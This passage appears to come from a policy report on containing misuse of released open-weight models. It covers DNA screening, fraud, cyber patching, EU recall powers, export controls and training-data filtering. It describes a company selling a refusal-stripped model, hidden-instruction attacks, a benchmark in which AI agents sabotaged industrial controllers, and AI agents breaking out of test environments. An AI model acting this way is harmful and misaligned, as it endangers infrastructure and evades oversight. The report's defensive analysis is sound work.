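Whether it does so depends on its business. In September 2026, a company called Abliteration AI began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 whose refusals it had weakened. Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026) reports that the company advertises the model for offensive hacking operations and security testing, and keeps the modified weights on its own servers. Customers who could not run such a large model themselves can therefore use it without safeguards. But the company also has their accounts and payment details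 and could stop the service for everybody, an opportunity that a published download would not offer.

Companies that supply the computing can sometimes step in too. When Civitai's visitors generated images on its website, a company called OctoML did the computing on servers it rented from Amazon. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that OctoML's executives had discussed images that might count as child sexual abuse material. Civitai and OctoML both introduced new measures after the journalists' investigation. Any of the three companies could have refused to help produce the images, but each could also assume that moderation was another company's job.

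Cloud providers can see the least of what a model is doing, and customers often choose them on the understanding that nobody will read their data. But a provider can check a customer's identity before renting out enough processors to run a very large model. This check is most useful for models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which need data-centre equipment. It has no effect on a small model that runs on a home computer, and a criminal may pass it with a stolen identity or use a server that an honest customer has left unsecured.

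Finding those open servers is a more promising task for cloud providers, because they can scan their own networks without reading anyone's conversations. In SentinelLABS' study, the largest cloud companies hosted 32% of the exposed servers, or about 56,000. These companies know which customer each server belongs to, so they can send a warning and cut the connection if the customer ignores it. Another 32% were on home and telephone networks, where SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no contract or legal authority to act. An internet provider could still pass on a warning to the subscriber.

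### Are there security advisories for models?

When researchers find a flaw in an industrial controller, the manufacturer or a coordinating body publishes an advisory. The advisory includes an identifying number for the flaw, a list of affected products and instructions for owners, even if no patch will ever exist. Rockwell's notice about its controllers' secret key is an example.

Serving software already has this system. Cyera reported the memory flaw to Ollama, and once the flaw had a CVE number, other organisations could pass on the warning. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* informs the company's customers, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) provides a machine-readable record that lets organisations check automatically whether they have an affected version. Nobody contacts every holder, but those who run such checks will learn of the flaw.

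The system can still give holders confusing advice. On 22 April, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a warning about a very similar Ollama flaw under a different number. CERT/CC wrote in *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) that it had been unable to reach Ollama and that no patch was available. It advised holders to restrict or disable uploads, keep servers on trusted networks and accept models only from sources they could verify. Ollama had shared its fix for Cyera's flaw eight weeks earlier. If the two reports concern the same flaw, holders who read only CERT/CC's warning would not have known that they could repair it, although the interim advice was sound either way.

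Flaws in the weights fit this system less well. Hugging Face takes reports, through its website and by email, of models that break its rules, but a model that follows hidden instructions does not break them. Government institutes such as CAISI publish tests of particular models, which people with a copy of the model can read if they know the tests exist. SentinelLABS argues that open models need procedures for disclosing flaws and coordinating the response, because a few laboratories produce these models and people deploy them everywhere.

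A useful advisory for the water utility's maintenance assistant would have to name the affected weights by hash and list the compressed and fine-tuned versions that researchers had tested. It would describe which inputs cause the failure and how often, and include a harmless test that the utility could run on its own copy. It would also recommend a step the utility could take, such as adding a rule to the guard model, taking an operation away from the broker or switching to a named replacement. Listing the affected versions is the hardest part. Ollama's advisory could identify them as "before 0.17.1", but a popular model has thousands of descendants with no common numbering, and their makers may not have recorded what they changed.

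Deciding when to publish a flaw is also harder than it is for ordinary software. Researchers usually give a company time to prepare a patch, often 90 days, and then publish. Waiting cannot produce a patch for weights that people have already downloaded. Publishing immediately shows attackers what to try, but staying silent leaves careful holders without the information they need to adjust their filters. A reasonable compromise is to tell large inference providers and the makers of guard models a few weeks before everyone else. This works for prompt injection, because holders want protection from it. It helps less with removable refusals, because an advisory would mostly reach people who were not going to misuse the model.

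A warning on a model's download page will not reach someone who downloaded the model last year and has had no reason to return. Serving software is a better way to deliver warnings, because it runs wherever the model does and often checks for its own updates. It could compare the hash of each model it loads with a public list of models with known flaws and show a warning if it finds a match, without sending the holder's data to anyone. The check would miss altered copies, and a hostile holder could switch it off. It would also need better protection than Ollama's Windows updater had, because an attacker who controlled the list could hide a real warning or direct holders to a malicious replacement.

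## What limits the harm when the person running the model is hostile?

A criminal can switch off every safeguard on his own machine, but the model only produces text, images, code or commands. To do most kinds of harm, he still has to buy something, break into something or persuade someone. The people who run the laboratory suppliers, networks, banks and websites he needs can still stop him.

### From the model's output to the harm

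A harmful plan takes several steps, and other people or systems may be able to interrupt it at each one. A fraudster who sends a phishing email, for example, still has to get past the mail filter, the victim and the bank.

Some steps in a harmful plan are chokepoints because they require a particular service or supply, whichever model the person uses. A safeguard at a chokepoint doesn't require the model developer's help, and it also works against someone who used a closed model or a textbook.

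| Harm | What the person needs besides the model | Who can interrupt the plan | What limits the damage afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | Materials, a laboratory and practical skill | DNA suppliers and laboratories | Disease monitoring, protective equipment and vaccines |
| Cyberattack | A weak system that he can reach | Software makers and network owners | Backups and manual operation |
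| Fraud | A victim who believes the story and pays | Mail and phone companies, the victim and banks | Frozen accounts and refunds |
| Abusive images | Often only a photograph | Websites and payment companies, once he shares or sells the images | Removal of the images |

Other people have more chances to intervene when more steps remain between the model's answer and the harm. NTIA's *Public Safety* notes that the design may not be the hardest part of making a biological or chemical weapon, because somebody still needs equipment and expertise to produce the agent. By contrast, a person who generates an abusive image has done some of the harm before anyone else is involved.

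### Biology: checking orders for DNA

Laboratories routinely order DNA online. They send a supplier a sequence, a string of chemical letters, and the supplier builds the molecule and ships it. In 2002, researchers used synthetic DNA to build a poliovirus from scratch. The material cost them $300,000 and would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the American think tank IFP.

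*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes two checks that suppliers make when they screen an order. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of sequences from regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, the supplier checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want that sequence, as a vaccine researcher might. The supplier can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

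IFP and its partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other possible points for interrupting a biological attack, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it reveals much more about the buyer's purpose than an order for pipettes. The market is also small, with about 200 companies worldwide making gene-length DNA, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States.

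Screening software works well on ordinary sequences. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool in a blind test organised by NIST detected more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. AI protein-design tools make screening harder because they can rewrite a dangerous sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but may still work. Researchers showed in 2025 that such sequences could get past some screening tools. They then helped develop a patch, after which the software missed only 3%, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

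*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of four patched tools, using short pieces of AI-altered sequences. Two of the tools recognised them reliably down to 50 letters, and the other two improved after an upgrade. At 50 letters, the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. All four look for similarity to known threats, so they would miss a working design that resembled nothing in the database. Wittmann and colleagues think that current design tools largely cannot produce one, and that no replacement for today's screening method is ready.

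Suppliers' actual performance is much less reassuring. In a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply disguised DNA from which someone could have reconstructed a regulated influenza virus. The suppliers' trade body objected that the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at MIT and had screened them correctly. That is a reasonable defence of the customer checks, but it doesn't show that the software recognised the sequences. IFP reports that later unpublished studies, done with industry and government, also found screening inadequate. A person can also avoid the software by ordering from a company that doesn't use it.

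Cost is one reason companies don't screen. Nearly all their customers are honest, so most alerts are false, as are most alerts from a guard model when few users are hostile. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* describes a study of BLAST, a common search tool, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated similarity to a dangerous sequence. Someone has to investigate such alerts. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

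### How many suppliers have to screen

IFP argues that screening can work even if some suppliers are careless, and compares it with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police trace stolen cars. Fewer than 2% of cars had one, but thefts fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars did. In IFP's model of an attacker's choices, screening does little good when 10% or 20% of suppliers take part, but its value rises quickly once more than 50% to 60% do. IFP's goal for 2030 is that more than 80% of suppliers screen and that 90% recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

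If both targets were met and the attacker chose a supplier at random, the chance of catching one dangerous order would be about 72% (0.8 × 0.9). Someone who could keep trying without consequences would soon succeed, so much depends on whether the supplier reports the first suspicious order and the police act on it. The 80% figure also comes from a model whose assumptions nobody can test against real attacks, since IFP knows of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

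### The law on DNA screening in late 2026

The United States has only recently introduced penalties to enforce DNA screening. A 2024 framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but President Trump rescinded it in May 2025 and ordered a replacement within three months. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, it takes full effect in October 2027.

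Under the new policy, anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with NIST-verified software, confirm customers' identities, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes these measures but notes that they don't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to these customers has little reason to pay for screening.

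Certification also conflicts with IFP's advice to keep attackers uncertain. Researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker who learns this can avoid them. A law that covered every supplier would largely remove the conflict.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that these machines can bypass suppliers' checks altogether. New machines will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older machines are already in use (王, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 2026). The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Like a released model, a synthesizer already sold may stay in use without the new safeguard.

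Two bills in Congress would go further. The Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would have the Commerce Department write binding rules for every company selling synthetic DNA or synthesizers in the United States. The House has a similar bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. Scientists and AI developers have supported mandatory screening in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

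Elsewhere, the UK has had screening guidance since October 2024, the EU is considering a mandatory rule in its proposed Biotech Act, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. IFP found an early example in Germany, where a supplier adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

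### Fraud and abusive images: safeguards that act late

A DNA supplier can stop a plan months before anyone gets hurt, but banks and websites usually have much less time. A bank sees a fraudulent payment only after the fraudster has convinced the victim, and it may not recognise the receiving account as suspicious until several victims have complained.

The most dependable protection is to check a request through a channel that the fraudster doesn't control. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's finance chief and other colleagues, and transferred about $25 million. A call to the finance chief on a known number would probably have exposed the fraud, however good the fake was. Software that looks for signs of AI would be a weaker safeguard, because image and voice generators keep improving and honest companies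 also use AI to write messages.

A delay before large or unusual payments gives the victim and the bank time to reconsider. Banks have been reluctant to delay customers' payments, but governments can change the banks' incentives. Since October 2024, British banks have generally had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both have a reason to stop the payment.

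Abusive images are harder to stop because the person making them may not need anything from anyone else. Websites can recognise known images by comparing them with lists of hashes that still match after resizing or small edits. A newly generated image isn't on these lists until someone finds and reports it. Classifiers can look for new material, but they make mistakes. Investigators may also waste time searching for a child who doesn't exist while a real one needs help.

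Since May 2026, US law has required platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The victim first has to discover the image, and other people may have saved it by then. Payment companies can act earlier against people who make such images for money, and their pressure contributed to Civitai's ban on models of real people. These companies have no influence over people who make images for themselves or share them for free.

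Nobody can say with much confidence how well these measures work. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of AI being used for fraud, blackmail and intimate images, but little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are.

### Cyber: repairing flaws before attackers use them

Hackers don't need a supplier the way someone ordering DNA does. An attacker with a model and an internet connection can search for any vulnerable system. The best response is to leave fewer weaknesses, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws to fix.

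Zhang describes the usual argument that attackers have the advantage because they need only one attack to succeed, while defenders have to guard against every attack. Software makers have the advantage of knowing how their code is supposed to work and being able to search it before they release it. They can also protect millions of users with one repair, though only if those users install it.

Defenders gain more if they get the strongest models first. Anthropic initially withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability, and offered restricted access through a programme called Project Glasswing. A small water utility benefits if the makers of its firewall and office software have access and send it the resulting updates. It doesn't need access itself, and would probably lack the staff to use it. A company outside the programme whose software is just as widely used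 would be at a disadvantage.

Open models also help defenders who have to keep their data in-house, but they can't provide a head start, because attackers can download them the same day.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the leading models and its wide availability. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. The buffer ends because reproducing a capability gets cheaper and smaller models catch up.

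Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models with dangerous abilities, and researchers can predict those abilities earlier so that preparation starts sooner. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, a very short delay compared with the time repairs take.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models catch up with closed ones in hacking, by AISI's July estimate | 4 to 7 months |
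| Organisations repair flaws in firewalls and similar devices that attackers are already using | Median of 32 days, with almost half not fully repaired within the year |
| The Ollama memory flaw gets a public identifier after Cyera's report | 88 days |
| US DNA screening rules take full effect after the order of May 2025 | About 29 months |
| Rockwell repairs the exposed key in its controllers | Never |

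The firewall figures, from Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, suggest that a well-run company can install a great many updates within four to seven months. But many organisations will not have finished by then, and attackers can search the internet for them.

In biology, part of the buffer may already be gone. In early 2025, OpenAI said its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for this ability had begun. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b. Zhang reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. A test score doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. Still, the new American screening rules won't take full effect until more than two years after that release.

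### PHP's emergency fixes in October 2026

The buffer gives defenders months to prepare for a new level of hacking ability. But once the fix for a flaw is public, they may have only days to install it, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 has already turned public Firefox fixes into working attacks.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Defenders had therefore found the flaws and prepared fixes before any known attack, as the buffer is supposed to allow.

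But word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before fixes were in place. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. The owners gave up some service while the faulty software was exposed, a compensating control much like an industrial isolation plan. A small shop might not have heard the news in time, or might have had nobody available to make the change.

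According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026), attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable by 26 October, but no mass attacks had been reported. This is encouraging, but five days is too short to judge the outcome. Some sites probably went much longer without the fix, and attackers who break in quietly have no reason to announce it.

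PHP also had advantages that other software lacks. It has active developers, the news reached the whole industry at once, and an administrator can usually update a web server in minutes. Plant operators with an old controller have few of these advantages.

### Controllers that cannot use the time to patch

AI-assisted attacks also target the unpatchable controllers that served as the example for containing AI. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *PLCBench* whether AI agents could cause lasting physical harm through a programmable logic controller (PLC). They connected four commercial controllers to four simulated industrial processes and ran agents based on five families of language models. The agents had network access to the controller and were told what harm to cause, but they had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which settings mattered.

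In 75 of 240 runs, or 31.3%, the agent reached its goal and kept the process in a harmful state. The runs took about half an hour of controller time on average. At least one attempt succeeded for every combination of controller and process. In 98 runs, the agent failed before it obtained a single valid reading. In another 62, it changed something that affected the process but could not sustain the harm.

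The controllers were real but the pumps and other machinery were not, so the results leave out some things that can stop an attack in a working plant, such as a mechanical valve. Zhou and colleagues also did not test whether the agents could get into the network, which the firewalls and gateways in front of the water utility's PLC are meant to prevent. A controller open to the internet, like many of those in recent attacks, gives an agent the same access the tested agents started with.

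In the study, among agents that had managed to influence the process, 44.2% reached their goal when they had limited information about its state and 64.0% when they had more. A utility that blocks outside commands but shares detailed live readings may therefore still be helping an attacker. It should restrict who can see those readings as well as who can change the settings.

Some controllers have no patch, and replacing them all could take many years. But in the few months of the adaptation buffer, a utility can disconnect controllers from the internet, lock their switches in the Run position, change default passwords and practise running the pumps by hand. It should start by updating its firewalls and remote-access gateways, because a flaw that a model finds in one of them may expose every controller behind it.

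### Can society adapt in time?

Toner prefers adaptation to a lasting effort to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. As a given capability gets cheaper, a government would have to watch more and more people and computers to control it, and would still fail in the end. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons require enriched uranium. Model weights have no such physical bottleneck. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) instead presents adaptation as a crucial complement to limits on what models can do.

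Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work. The buffer may be too short, several threats may arrive together, or infrastructure companies may be unable to change their practices quickly. A new technique might also make already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave hardly any buffer.

Another difficulty is that societies usually adapt by learning from failures. Banks improved their checks after customers lost money, and plant operators learned from the attacks in Poland and Ukraine. This can work for fraud and most cyberattacks, where each loss is limited and the lessons help protect the next target. But it does little for the early victims, and a person whose intimate images have spread may never get them all removed.

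An engineered virus could kill millions of people before anyone had applied the lessons of its release. IFP points out that the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, still left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. IFP therefore values DNA screening mainly as a way to gain time while researchers develop better vaccines, treatments and protective equipment.

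Some experts consider this danger exaggerated. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening requirements are largely for show because research institutions already oversee dangerous work. But that oversight doesn't reach a person working alone outside an institution, who is the main concern when a capable model is free to download. The lack of past attacks with synthetic DNA suggests the risk was low in earlier decades, when such work took rare skills, but it is weaker evidence about a time when AI can supply some of those skills.

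Adaptation is therefore a reasonable main strategy against fraud and ordinary hacking, but safeguards against a pandemic must be in place before an open model has the relevant ability. Screening is the most advanced of these safeguards, but it has gaps that better software will not close. Gronvall notes that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. Those investments would also help against a natural outbreak, so they would be worth making even if nobody ever misused a model to cause one.

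## Can a flawed model be withdrawn by law or replaced?

The NCSC tells plant operators to treat the safeguards around obsolete equipment as temporary and to set a date for replacing the equipment. A careful holder of a flawed model can also set a date for replacing it. Governments and developers have much less power to make other holders give up their copies.

### A retirement date for a model

A firewall's manufacturer usually announces when it will stop issuing security updates, and owners plan the replacement around that date. Nobody can push updates to published weights, so whoever holds a frozen model has to set the replacement date themselves. The weights don't change, but the model can become harder to protect. The guard model's developers may stop maintaining it, new versions of the serving software may no longer load the old file, and attackers get more time to practise on their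 own copies. When the water utility installs its maintenance assistant, it could decide to replace the model after eighteen months, or sooner if someone publishes an attack that the guard model cannot be trained to block.

Replacing a model is easier than replacing a PLC because no pump has to stop. The utility can run the new model beside the old one for a few weeks, give both the same supplier emails and compare the drafts. It then has to repeat its hidden-instruction tests and reset the guard's threshold, since the new model will fail in different cases. It also has to delete the old weights from the server, the backups and any laptops, or somebody may restore a backup and use the old model again.

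The US government already requires its agencies to replace some equipment. In February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which covers firewalls, routers and similar devices at the edge of a network. Civilian federal agencies had three months to list the devices that manufacturers no longer support, and have up to eighteen months to remove them. A government could similarly publish the hashes of models with serious flaws and order its agencies to delete those models.

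Such an order would work on the agencies because they have to obey it. But a model is a file, so it is harder to find than a firewall, which has to be connected to the network to do its job. The benefit would also be narrower, because deleting every government copy of a model leaves a criminal's copy as useful as before, whereas an agency that removes its last unsupported firewall closes a way into its own network.

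### The European Union's recall power

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, gives the European Commission power over models that are already on the market. *Article 93* lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model, usually the developer, to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Although this is a request, a provider that fails to comply risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million.

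The European Commission would normally take several steps before a recall. Its AI Office prefers informal talks with developers and may use its formal powers if the talks are not sufficient (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*). According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the office can first demand documents, then test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and finally request changes or a recall. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

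These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, after AI agents had broken out of test environments, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for details of those incidents. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January.

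Both investigations would concern models that the companies can switch off themselves, so they may provide little guidance on published weights. They also raise the question of how far the powers cover a model still in testing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) found that legal experts disagree on this, because the Act regulates products on the market. The question would not arise with a published model, because weights are on the market once a developer offers them to Europeans as part of its business, even if the download is free.

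The AI Office also has few people for this work. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise.

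### If the Commission recalled Kimi K3

The Act's definition of a recall fits published weights badly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines recalling an AI system as any measure "aiming to achieve" its return to the provider, or aiming to take it out of service or disable it. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent its further supply. Both definitions concern AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and the article doesn't define either term separately for models.

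Suppose the Commission applied the same meanings to models and asked Moonshot to recall Kimi K3, whose safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot could not disable copies that people had already downloaded. But the definition depends on a measure's aim, so the company might satisfy it by removing the download page and warning the holders it could identify.

| Copy of Kimi K3 | What the recall could achieve | What it would leave |
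|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | Moonshot stops serving European customers | Service to customers elsewhere |
| Moonshot's page on Hugging Face | Moonshot removes the files or blocks European visitors | Earlier downloads and copies that other people have uploaded |
| A European hosting company | The company hears of the recall and probably stops offering the model | Article 93 addresses the provider, so the request does not bind the host |
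| A European hospital | A warning, if Moonshot knows the hospital has the model | The model runs until the hospital stops using it |
| A fraudster's computer | Nothing | The fraudster's use of the model |
| Copies outside the EU | Nothing, unless Moonshot removes the files worldwide | All existing copies |

The recall would work best on organisations that want to obey the law. A hospital that kept using K3 after an official recall would have trouble justifying it to its patients or insurer. UK AI Security Institute staff point out that halting downloads can slow a model's spread. That benefit is greatest in the first hours and days, but the Commission's procedure is likely to take much longer because it involves talks, document requests and evaluations.

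Developers can also try to control a released model through a licence that forbids certain uses, and can sue a holder who breaks its terms. To do this, the developer must find the holder and a court that will enforce the licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Meta's open models were put to military use in China although the licence prohibited it.

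### US export controls after publication

The US export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone within hours. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time. The order worked so quickly because every request passed through a company that had to obey it.

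Once a model's weights are published, the government has no company it can call on to withdraw them. Export controls apply when goods, software or technology leave a country or pass to a foreigner, and both have already happened with a file that anyone can download. US export rules also generally exempt lawfully published technology and software. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

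The most obvious time for the government to intervene is before release, when it could require a licence for a particular set of weights. After release, it could still restrict exports of the advanced chips that the largest models need, though this would not affect smaller models.

American export controls are also a poor fit for the strongest open models, because these come from China and are not exported from the United States. The US government can instead restrict how American companies use them. US officials have considered such measures, according to *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay on dri.es by Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal. A ban on use would mainly remove copies from companies with lawyers, which are the holders most likely to have added safeguards.

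### China's draft of October 2026

China could do more than any other country about future releases of the strongest open models, because Chinese companies publish them. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

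Some entries cover the same hacking abilities that worry Western governments. In ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry lists AI-driven generation of malicious code as banned from export and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as restricted. It warns that hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure.

But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. This covers the weights of GLM-5.3, since a government cannot control the export of something already available worldwide. New open-source releases would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would be approved almost as soon as a company applies. Banned technologies cannot get a licence, so automatic licensing presumably helps only with restricted ones. The ministry's answers do not make clear whether a general-purpose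 model that happens to be good at hacking would count as banned or restricted.

The draft is also more lenient towards companies that keep their weights. According to Yicai's *商务部：有关措施正式实施后 绝大部分人工智能技术仍可以自由出口* (2026), installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but letting foreigners use it through an API, app or website would not. The distinction makes sense for containment because a company can cut off an API later, but the automatic licences largely cancel the distinction for open weights.

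Companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the draft appeared. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later, so the draft has not stopped major open releases.

### Bills before Congress

The United States has no law that requires developers to get approval before publishing weights. The Trump administration has a voluntary safety review for new models, but it apparently excludes open-weight ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models.

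Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest attempt to regulate models before release, because it would require approval for advanced ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

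Liability could make developers more careful before they publish a model, but it would be hard to apply afterwards. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model and connects it to patients' records without a broker, and the model sends the records to a stranger. The developer trained the model to be helpful, and the hospital gave it access to the records. Buytaert argues that responsibility should follow control, so that developers answer for testing and release, libraries for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. Under this division, the hospital would answer for the missing broker. A developer would owe no duty to people harmed by deliberate misuse unless it should have foreseen that misuse when it decided to publish.

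### Does a safer successor drive out the old model?

If nobody can remove the old copies of a model, its developer can try to draw users away from them. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers who withdraw a harmful model can make it obsolete sooner by offering a safer version. They don't need the power to recall copies or a list of who holds them, but the approach depends on people preferring the new model.

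Many users do move to newer models. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. But downloads mainly reflect new use, since people who are content with an old model have no reason to download it again. The scans in *Ollama in the Wild* are a better measure of copies already in use. Many models appeared only briefly, but a few popular ones, such as Llama 3, appeared almost every day, and a flaw in one of these would affect the most people.

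Even people with no harmful purpose may refuse a safer model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some users missed its warmth, which was close to the flattery that OpenAI had tried to reduce that spring. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following February, but users could have kept running it if the weights had been public.

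A company that uses a model for ordinary work is easier to persuade. It will switch if the successor does the job better or more cheaply and testing the change doesn't cost too much. The developer can help by keeping the same input format, publishing compressed versions on the day of release and listing what has changed. Serving software could also offer the successor by default when someone asks for the old model by name.

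Someone who wants to use Kimi K3 for hacking has no such reason to switch. If the old model falls behind, they can move to the most capable open model from another developer, such as GLM-5.3. A safer successor therefore reduces misuse only if other developers take similar care, and even then the old copies keep their abilities.

How dangerous those abilities remain depends on the kind of harm. Software makers keep fixing flaws, so an old model that was good at attacking the browsers of 2026 may find far fewer flaws to exploit in those of 2028, at least on systems whose owners install updates. It would remain dangerous to a pump controller that nobody can patch. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen hardly ages, because human biology changes so slowly. Obsolescence therefore reduces the danger from hacking ability more than the danger from biological knowledge, and new techniques could make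 the old model more capable in both areas.

### What a successor can lack from birth

A developer can make a successor safer by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, which is no longer possible for a model that has already been trained. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data without text related to biological threats.

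Their filter worked in two stages. A simple program searched every document for suspicious terms and flagged any that contained at least two. A small language model then classified the flagged documents by topic, so that harmless biology texts using the same terms could be kept. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Running both stages took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

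The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on related biology that are not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did badly on these questions but matched the ordinary model on other subjects. The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

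An attacker who removes such safeguards only has to restore knowledge that is still in the weights, but would have to teach that knowledge from scratch to a model trained on filtered data. Fine-tuning can't give an old model this protection, because the model was already trained on the material. A developer would have to train a new model, which careful holders could switch to, but every old copy would remain unchanged.

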